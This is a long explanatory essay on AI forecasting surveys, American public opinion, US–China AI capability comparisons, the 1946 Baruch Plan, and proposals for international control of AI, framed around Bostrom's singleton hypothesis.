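For singleton theory, the pace of improvement after human-level AI matters as much as the date, because a project can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it pulls away from its rivals. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at everything within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence. So the typical researcher treated the fast take-off in Bostrom's book as unlikely but possible. Grace and colleagues did not ask how far the first project would be ahead of the next, which Bostrom's argument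 also depends on. The median chance given to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

### How the forecasts have fared

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with other colleagues, and a journal published the results in October 2025. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these dates for a 50% chance:

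| Survey | Replies | Machines better at all tasks | All jobs automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

(Their 2136 is two years earlier than the original 122 years imply.)

The forecast for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between summer 2022 and autumn 2023. ChatGPT came out in between, which suggests that researchers were reacting to events more than foreseeing them. The forecasts for tasks and jobs were still about 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. In 2023, respondents who named a year put a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

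Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but their median estimate of the chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow within two years stayed at 10% in all three surveys.

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, and some of the forecast dates have now passed. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but in 2023 researchers still placed this in the future. Respondents were too cautious about games and language. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 Atari games in 2020, about five years ahead of the forecast, and chatbots could write a good school history essay well before the forecast date of 2026.

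The largest errors were in mathematics. Forecasts from 2016 gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, by about 2050, and of routinely proving new theorems fit for a top journal by about 2060. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. One proof doesn't show that AI can do this routinely, but 2060 now looks much too late.

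*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that AI experts have no track record of predicting when general AI will arrive, and that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about it. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to build such a record by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its panel, which started in June 2025 and also includes superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting world events. Respondents spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about 12 minutes on the 2016 survey.

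The panel's eighth wave is the newest large survey of this kind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it covered when general AI might arrive and repeated a question from the first wave about AI's effect on society by 2040. In 2025 the median expert had expected AI to be as important by 2040 as the most important technology of a century.

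The panel's experts have been too cautious in the forecasts that events have already tested. In an earlier wave, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. AI solved one 14 years before the deadline. A single success can't refute a probability, but it suggests that the experts underestimated AI, as they did on the programming test.

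Forecasters who work closer to the subject have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a group of mostly junior AI professionals who worry about AI's risks. Their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly right. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the same people underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care. Their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date, although the survey's definition also covered physical work.

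Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a similar split in a well-known set of predictions about the years up to 2026. The technical ones held up, while most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. This makes it harder to use forecasts to judge the singleton hypothesis. Surveys can help narrow down when a lab might build human-level AI, but whether governments would let that lab keep its lead is a political question, and forecasters have a poor record on those.

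### What Americans thought in 2018

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of the public rather than experts. Baobao Zhang, a doctoral student at Yale, had also worked on the 2016 survey. YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018 and selected 2,000 who together resembled the American population. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis beforehand so that they could not search the data for striking results afterwards.

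After reading a short definition of AI with five examples, 41% of respondents supported developing it, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral and 10% didn't know. Support was much higher among college graduates (57%) than among people who had not gone beyond high school (29%), and higher among men (47%) than women (35%). It was 59% in households earning over $100,000 a year and 33% in those earning under $30,000. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may be less enthusiastic when automation threatens their jobs.

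High-level machine intelligence was less popular, with 31% in favour and 27% against. More people expected it to harm humanity (34%) than to help it (26%), and 12% thought the result could be as bad as extinction. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers in the same way as the expert survey had, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, 35 years before the researchers' date. Part of the gap may come from the public survey's easier definition, which required machines to beat only the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained much of it, since a pilot survey with a different definition had given similar results. Expert forecasts have since moved a long way towards the public's date, which seemed naive in 2018.

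Most respondents (82%) agreed that AI or robots need careful management, but they had much less confidence in any particular manager. Half trusted university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and 49% trusted the American military to do so. Forty-one percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI, and 26% had that much confidence in the federal government. Facebook ranked last for both developing and managing AI.

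Respondents rated the United Nations about as poorly as America's federal and state governments. This was discouraging for both Bostrom's idea of a singleton formed by agreement and the international agencies in Dafoe's agenda. But respondents gave fairly high marks to intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory. An agency might therefore start with more goodwill if it looked more like a laboratory than a government, though about one in five people didn't know what to think of the less familiar organisations.

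Zhang and Dafoe also had people rate 13 problems in governing AI. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* later presented these results with those on trust. Respondents were most concerned about privacy, surveillance, cyberattacks and fake content online. They rated a failure of critical AI systems that kills at least a tenth of humanity below AI that makes harmful decisions while doing its job. Zhang and Dafoe think people rated the larger disaster lower because it seemed unlikely. If so, other AI problems were more likely to win votes than the catastrophes that led FHI to study AI.

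The survey asked people what they wanted, but it measured something weaker than consent, because a respondent who ticks "somewhat support" after reading a paragraph about AI has not agreed to any institution or risk. Most respondents also thought that Google Search, Google Translate and Netflix recommendations did not use AI. The sample was entirely American, so it excluded people like the girl in an Azerbaijani village whose missing consent the desiderata paper had raised as a concern. Zhang and Dafoe planned further surveys in Europe and China, and called their first results "more suggestive than conclusive".

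### The arms race experiment

To see whether arguments about an arms race would change people's minds, Zhang and Dafoe ran an experiment within the survey. Every respondent read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

- One argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior official from the National Security Council.
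- Another warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave the same warning but appealed to the common good of humanity, and quoted Stephen Hawking.

Respondents then judged two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this makes the race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this means giving up some of its advantages.

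On average, people weakly agreed with both policies. The correlation between the two answers was close to zero (−0.05). If people had seen the policies as alternatives, those who favoured one would have tended to reject the other, and the correlation would have been strongly negative. The article with Musk's warning slightly reduced support for military investment. The other two articles had no detectable effect, and none of the three increased support for cooperation.

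The American public in 2018 held no attitude as definite as the fixed enmity in the 2013 race model. A nationalist article failed to stir people up, which is mildly reassuring given the concern in the agenda about another public alarm like the one over Sputnik. But a short text in an online survey is a much weaker stimulus than a Soviet satellite passing overhead, so we can infer little from the experiment about how Americans would react to a real shock.

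Respondents also estimated the chances that the two countries could cooperate on particular problems. The average estimates ranged from 40% for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties to 48% for making AI systems follow human values.

### American opinion in 2026

Americans have since become more familiar with AI and more uneasy about its pace. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 63%, from February. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports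 that more adults expect AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on society and on themselves.

We can't draw a trend from 2018 to 2026 because the questions differ, and a person can support developing AI and still want it to slow down. The change in which groups worry is more informative. In 2018, Democrats and people under 38 were more likely than others to support developing AI. In 2026, 76% of Democrats thought it was moving too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans, and people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

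Competition with China comes fairly low on the public's list of priorities for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 people called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, and 2 in 10 preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China. This result may look so much clearer than Zhang and Dafoe's partly because the Fox poll made voters choose, while Zhang and Dafoe let people agree with both of their statements.

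There is still no one whom most people trust to manage AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well and 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it. In the Fox poll, 28% of voters said the industry itself should oversee AI, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

Respondents agreed most strongly on human control, but that result is the least informative for anyone designing an institution. They did not say which humans should be in charge, so their answer is compatible with anything from a world republic to a world dictatorship.

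### How Ding measured China's AI

A decisive strategic advantage requires one actor to be well ahead of the others. In 2017, after China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI, many commentators thought China might soon be in that position. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) checked this view against Chinese-language sources, some of which he translated himself, and the figures he could find for China and the United States.

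Jeffrey Ding compared countries on four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he chose one or more measurable quantities and calculated each country's share of the world total. He averaged the shares within each driver, then averaged the four results to get what he called the AI Potential Index.

| Driver | What Ding counted | China | United States |
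|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a major AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies; investment from 2012 to 2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | **Average of the four** | **17** | **33** |

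For hardware, for example, China had 4% of semiconductor production and 7.6% of the funding for the reprogrammable chips, which average 5.8%.

Ding tested his choice to weight the drivers equally. Qi Lu, the chief operating officer of the Chinese company Baidu, had argued that data would matter more than everything else. Ding calculated that data would need over four times the weight of each other driver before China drew level with America. But if *w* is the weight of data relative to each other driver, his figures give China a total of 20*w* + 48.5 and America 5.5*w* + 124.6, which are equal only when *w* is about 5.2.

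The proxies are a weaker point than the weights. Ding used mobile phone users because he could find no estimate of America's share of the world's data. He stresses that graphics processors are the best chips for training AI. Four of America's top ten chip-makers specialised in them and none of China's did, but the index has no separate item for them and counts funding for a less important type of chip. The commercial score depends on the year. Chinese start-ups received 11.3% of the world's AI start-up funding in 2016 and 48% in 2017, when they received more than American ones. With only the 2017 figure for the commercial sector, the index would be 23 for China and 32 for the United States. Ding presents the index as a first estimate and says that the relative sizes matter more than the numbers.

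The press was less careful. Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) treated China's share of the world's resources as a measure of how good its AI was. A country with half as many researchers and half as much money might still produce equally good systems, only fewer of them. Ding told Axios that "some of the rhetoric about China's AI advances has been overblown".

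On Ding's scale, 100 would mean that one country had complete control of AI. The leading country in 2018 scored 33, which counts against the idea that a state was about to dominate the world. It doesn't rule out a decisive strategic advantage, though, because an average over a whole country's chips, phones and start-ups wouldn't show a single project's lead of a few months.

### Four misconceptions about China

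The index supports only one of the four corrections in Ding's report, the one about China winning the AI race. The other three concern how China works.

Ding shows that local governments and companies had started on AI before the State Council's plan of July 2017, which many observers took as the beginning of Chinese AI policy. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier, and a national plan from 2016 had put AI sixth among 69 major tasks.

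In Ding's account, the central government guides development while ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments pursue their own interests, whereas observers tended to picture a single strategy set from the top. Foreign shareholders owned large parts of Tencent and Alibaba, and Chinese and American investors put money into start-ups in each other's countries. The China in Ding's report is therefore less unified than the competitors in the 2013 race model, and less separate from its rival.

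The last misconception was that nobody in China discussed AI ethics and safety. Ding points to a 2017 book from Tencent's research institute that called for strong regulation and "controlling spells" for AI, and to a seminar where Chinese legal scholars disagreed about how soon to regulate. But he also notes that only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons worked at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong.

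Ding uses Bostrom's phrase when he writes that military AI could provide a "decisive strategic advantage". But he found most of the Chinese academic writing on military AI abstract and speculative, and much of it was about the American research agency DARPA. The immediate motive for China's AI policy was economic growth. Ding acknowledges that this evidence is limited, since governments don't publish their most sensitive military projects.

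Ordinary Americans had the opposite impression of who was ahead. Zhang and Dafoe asked each respondent to rate the AI research of either the United States or China. Of those who rated the United States, 46% called its research above average or the best in the world, and 52% of those who rated China said the same of its research. Zhang and Dafoe cite Ding's index and warn that exaggerating China's strength could increase US-China tension, much as false beliefs about Soviet missiles increased US-Soviet tension in the 1950s. GovAI reports that dozens of news outlets cited Ding's report and that Georgetown University invited him to lecture to policymakers in Washington.

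### The gap in 2026

Eight years later, how far China trails the United States in AI depends much more on the measure. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* summarises Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers users prefer. But private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

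In Ding's figures for 2012 to 2016, American AI firms had received 6.6 times as much investment as Chinese ones. By 2025 the ratio was 23. It had more than tripled while the gap between the two countries' models had nearly closed, so an index based on inputs would have wrongly shown China falling further behind. But the private investment total excludes Chinese state funds, which Ding had already described, and a model ranking based on users' preferences may hide differences on difficult tasks that few users attempt.

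As in 2018, counts of research output don't show how influential the research is. China holds 74.2% of the world's AI patents, but American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents. Ding had similarly observed that China led in the number of papers but trailed in their influence.

Hardware was China's weakest driver in Ding's index, and the American government has since tried to keep it weak. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily log of AI news, records that in November 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, stopped shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, having already stopped selling them to China. The new halt was a response to American restrictions meant to limit Chinese use of data centres abroad. The log also records a Bloomberg report that some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, which had no approval for export to China,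 were running in at least two Chinese data centres linked to a company that the United States has blacklisted.

Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make the American lead harder to measure than it was in 2018. Ding's main hardware figure was each country's share of semiconductor production, which doesn't count the computing power that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or get from smuggled chips. An official who relied on production figures would overestimate the American lead, and one who assumed large-scale smuggling might underestimate it.

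People also disagree about what the race is for. According to an article in American Affairs, Americans widely see it as a sprint to artificial general intelligence, while leading Chinese thinkers see AI's potential quite differently. Ding had likewise warned that China might define winning in its own way. An article in China Leadership Monitor argues that wide adoption matters most for a technology with so many uses, and that a preoccupation with breakthroughs misses this. On that view, China's 54% share of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 may be a better guide to its prospects than a 2.7% gap between chatbots. Bostrom's idea of a decisive lead reflects the other view, that a single breakthrough can matter more than adoption on any scale. We can't determine which view is right from an index of national capability.

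## The Baruch Plan study and proposals for international control

For four years after August 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That is about as close as any modern state has come to a decisive strategic advantage, and in 1946 the American government formally offered to put the technology under an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) examine why the offer failed and what lessons it could offer for governing AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a working paper GovAI published that March. The phrase "international control" dates from the 1940s, when it meant placing atomic energy under a multilateral agreement or agency.

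Zaidi and Dafoe worked mainly from other historians' books, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*. They cover Washington much better than Moscow because the existing histories do. They warn that the whole episode counts as only one observation, because one large shock could have changed how it ended. They therefore pay less attention to the outcome than to how officials reacted to news, formed beliefs and changed their plans.

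### From Bohr to Gromyko

In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. He thought he had made a good impression on Roosevelt when they met, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

Six more proposals followed within two years.

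| Proposal | What international control would cover | What would happen to American bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Bohr, July 1944 | Full exchange of scientific information, with some guarantee of common security | Not specified |
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Free flow of scientific information, with international inspections | Not specified |
| Bush, November 1945 | Basic science first, then UN inspections, then practical know-how | Conversion to peaceful uses at the last stage |
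| Cohen and Pasvolsky, December 1945 | As in Bush's plan, but one stage could start before the previous one was complete | As in Bush's plan |
| Acheson and Lilienthal, March 1946 | A UN authority would own all fissionable material and run every activity with military uses | Handover at the end, with their final fate left open |
| Baruch, June 1946 | An authority would run only the dangerous activities, while private firms did the mining and refining | The United States would keep them until a late stage |
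| Gromyko, June 1946 | A ban on making or using atomic weapons, with no control of materials or research | Destruction within three months |

The most ambitious plan for international control of atomic energy came from a group of State Department consultants. Their leading member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the bomb. The group assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed giving the dangerous work to a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own the mines and refineries, run its own reactors, and research both weapons and peaceful uses. Countries could still build power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured", or treated so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it.

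Dafoe's 2018 agenda used this agency as its most powerful model of third-party control. The agency would not have been a singleton. Its designers wanted to spread its plants across many countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single state would gain an advantage if the agency or the UN broke down. A singleton able to defeat every threat to its supremacy would not need such a provision, but states might well insist on it before joining.

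Bernard Baruch, a financier and the American representative on the UN's atomic energy commission, changed the plan in ways that favoured the United States. Members of the Security Council would lose their veto on atomic matters, violators would face swift punishment that could include atomic attack, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Americans could therefore have learned what uranium the Soviet Union had and then left the agreement with their own bombs intact. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

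Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied a few days later with the opposite sequence. Countries would destroy their bombs first, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

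### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, and that removing any one of them would probably not have saved it.

The talks failed partly because the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union did not, so any order of steps toward international control gave one side an advantage. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. It had to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

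Inspection was another problem. To rule out a secret Soviet project, inspectors would have needed access to much of the country, and their findings could also have served as a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much. American officials valued the bomb as a cheap way to defend Europe and a source of diplomatic leverage, and most expected the United States to stay ahead for many years. Stalin wanted his own bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union.

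Even the talks carried risks. The Americans might have revealed how few bombs they had, or exposed their secret effort to corner the world's high-grade uranium. When Secretary of State James Byrnes negotiated directly with Moscow in December 1945, he offended Britain and France. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks Truman also weakened his hand by committing the United States to international control before getting anything in return. For the Soviets, openness might have weakened the regime, and any controlling agency would have answered to a UN in which America's allies had the majority.

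Better policymaking would probably not have been enough. Baruch, for instance, spent months fighting over the veto, although critics pointed out that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only under very different conditions:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior role in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in 1945.
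- The two countries have fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia.
- They are equal in both atomic and conventional forces.
- Their leaders are far more worried about an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats.

The verdict that failure was overdetermined is hard to reconcile with the warning about a single case. If it were correct, one shock should not have changed the result, yet the study lists Stalin's death as a possible exception. The argument also relies heavily on Stalin's attitude, where the sources are thinnest. The problems of sequence and inspection are stronger evidence because they would arise in any treaty between a leader and a challenger, whoever was in charge.

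### What happened in Washington

Two of the study's nine lessons are that agreement is hard to reach and that trying to reach it carries risks. The other seven are about people and politics, and some are more encouraging.

Radical ideas can become official policy. In June 1946 the United States proposed to the UN a world agency with a monopoly on part of an industry, an idea that would have sounded naive before the war. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this change to the shock of the bomb and to a war that had discredited ordinary politics.

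Supporters of international control had different reasons, and many changed their minds. In December 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson wanted Soviet concessions, such as more domestic freedom, in exchange for atomic information. By September 1945 he had dropped that condition and wanted a simple agreement among the great powers. He was about to retire, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates of idealistic policies should look for officials who are leaving office.

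Realists, who thought mainly in terms of national power, also supported the plan. Some hoped to please the public, or to have the Soviet Union blamed when talks failed. Byrnes set up the committee behind the Acheson-Lilienthal plan partly to keep atomic policy inside the State Department. These realists had enough influence to turn a proposal into policy, but they abandoned it as soon as it required real concessions.

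Secrecy did a great deal of damage by leaving American officials poorly informed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Bush and Conant had estimated in 1944 that another country could catch up in four, but secrecy rules kept experts who disagreed with Groves from arguing their case. A footnote in the study credits Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 race model, with a simple check that could have raised doubts about Groves's estimate. In 2011 dollars, the American bomb project had cost about $48 billion and the Soviet economy produced about $665 billion in 1946, so the Soviet Union could have paid for a similar project with about 7% of a year's output. The military also knew too little about the American arsenal. One war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only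 about seven at the end of that year.

The public influenced policy but was easily alarmed and often inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. News of Soviet spies the following February quickly reduced support for cooperation.

Scientists had great prestige and wrote the most detailed plan, but they had little influence once politicians took it over. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after their first private meeting and kept him away from policy. The scientists also made technical mistakes. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan depended on denaturing, which was speculative at the time and never worked as they had hoped. Zaidi and Dafoe still advise experts to put time into politics, where they may achieve more than with a little extra research.

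Policymaking as a whole was muddled. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted the choice. Baruch rewrote the plan partly out of vanity, because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan.

The body of the study contains a tenth lesson, missing from its list, that even a preventive war can attract serious support. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. But the public was tired of war, and officials who expected a long monopoly saw no need to hurry. Success was also doubtful. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, it didn't know where many of the targets were, and the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year.

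The American nuclear monopoly may be the most useful part of this history for the theory of decisive strategic advantage. The United States alone had the most destructive weapon in the world, but it did not become a singleton, partly because its leaders didn't try and partly because they could not have been sure of winning. Dominating the world would have taken many more bombs, better intelligence and a willing public. The limit on the number of weapons may not apply to AI, since a developer can copy a finished system much faster than anyone could build bombs in 1947.

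### How far AI resembles the bomb

Most of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list between AI and nuclear weapons make AI harder to control. Private companies develop AI, whereas governments ran the early atomic programmes. AI already has uses throughout the economy, and newcomers can enter the field more cheaply. Its dangers are harder to picture, accidents may be harder to prevent, and outsiders can't detect progress the way they can detect a nuclear test. Once a country can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, extra weapons add little, but no similar limit is apparent for AI.

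The politics also differed. In 1946 people had just lived through a world war and seen what the bomb did to two cities. AI may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers of 2021 knew more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946, and that their interests conflicted less. America's effort since then to keep advanced chips out of China weakens that contrast.

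Chips are the part of AI most like uranium, because developers need large numbers of them and few companies can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out two limits to the comparison. Border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but they have no similar way to detect smuggled chips. Inspection of nuclear facilities also took decades to build up and still has gaps, while AI is improving too fast to allow that much time.

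*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) compares several security agreements, which helps make up for the weakness of relying on a single case. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for checking compliance, and some members broke it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate their export controls, depends on consensus, so it is slow to adapt.

### One institution or many

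A year before the atomic study, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked a milder version of the same question in their paper *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They define centralisation as putting an issue under one umbrella organisation, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) does for most trade. Such a body would have much less power than the Atomic Development Authority. They consider six factors, with evidence mostly from trade and the environment.

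| Consideration | Effect on the case for one body | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For | Drafters of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules |
| Efficiency and participation | For | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements strain the budgets of poorer states |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | A trade round took 8 months with 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months with 125 parties from 1986 |
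| Breadth against depth | Against | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved intellectual property to the WTO, while campaigners left a stalled forum and won a landmine ban |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades |

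The trade-off between breadth and depth is especially difficult for AI. A central body is useful because it can impose strict rules on everyone who matters, but strict rules discourage powerful states from joining, and the leading AI powers have the most to lose if they do. Cihon and colleagues cite the international panel on AI that Canada and France proposed in 2018. The panel would have had no power to control anybody, yet the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the discussion moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

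A central body's brittleness is a smaller version of Bostrom's worry about a singleton, that one failure would affect everybody. Lobbyists need to win over only one organisation, and if an important one fails publicly, it can discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could do a lot of good, but that a bad one that nobody could replace might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expect AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being, and advise monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict one another, work together and fill the gaps between them before deciding whether to centralise.

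They give the six considerations no weights, so two in favour, two against and two uncertain don't settle the question. Their examples are also limited, because a country that cheats on tariffs gains some money, while one that cheats on an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage. The atomic talks are a better guide to that situation, though they are only one case.

### The evidence for and against a single authority

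The strongest historical argument for a controlling authority is that the people who understood atomic energy best thought nothing less would work. Oppenheimer's group considered inspection without ownership and rejected it. Later experience only partly supports their conclusion. The breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention show that a ban needs inspection, but not that an agency has to own the technology. The ozone treaty encouraged the use of climate-warming gases that other agreements were meant to reduce. That is a reason to coordinate treaties, but coordination doesn't require a monopoly.

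The evidence against such a body mostly concerns whether it could ever exist. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. States refused international control of atomic weapons in 1946, soon after Hiroshima, when only one country had them. They will probably be at least as reluctant to accept it for a technology that their companies already sell.

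There is almost no evidence about how a controlling authority would behave, because nobody has ever created one. The Baruch Plan's failure in 1946 therefore neither confirms nor refutes Bostrom's fear of a bad singleton that nobody can remove. The nearest cases are much weaker organisations. Critics accused the World Health Organization of giving companies too much influence during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s. Governments can leave or ignore both organisations, but they couldn't leave or ignore an agency with a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

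### A monopoly, a halt or shares

Rapid progress in AI after 2022 renewed interest in these questions. Some of the new proposals try to avoid a central authority. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggest certifying whole countries whose AI regulation meets international standards. Certified countries could refuse to import AI products from the others or to export specialised chips to them. Governments would have a commercial reason to comply, and no agency would need to run any AI projects. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects many overlapping institutions, some open to all states and some only to like-minded ones. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends expanding such a network instead of consolidating it.

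Emery-Xu and colleagues, including Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, doubt that standards of this kind can control military AI when states are racing. They see four options that might:

- Non-proliferation, in which states that have the technology keep it from spreading and agree on norms for its use.
- Verified limits on what anyone may develop, enforced by states or by an international body.
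- An international monopoly, in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI.
- Hegemony, in which one actor ends up in control through a growing lead or by making a temporary advantage permanent.

Non-proliferation is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent, but it may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons because software is easy to copy. Limits on development would address more of the risks, but they require intrusive monitoring, which great powers have not accepted before. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that cyber weapons lose most of their value once a rival knows about them. Inspectors can count missiles without making them less useful, but they can't inspect secret ways into an enemy's computers without doing so.

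A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, according to the same paper. This is probably because, if only one organisation may do a certain kind of work, inspectors who find it elsewhere don't have to determine its purpose. But states would have to give up national sovereignty. Hegemony is Bostrom's singleton, achieved through a decisive strategic advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues find it the most ethically troubling of the four but "perhaps not unlikely", and they see no reason to expect the winner to be as restrained as the United States was after 1945. They think it is too early to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is the most feasible.

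The most detailed plan for verified limits is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others.

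The draft limits the number of calculations a developer may use to train an AI. Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² training would be unrestricted. By the draft's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the maximum. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips using evidence such as supply records, electricity use and reports from whistleblowers.

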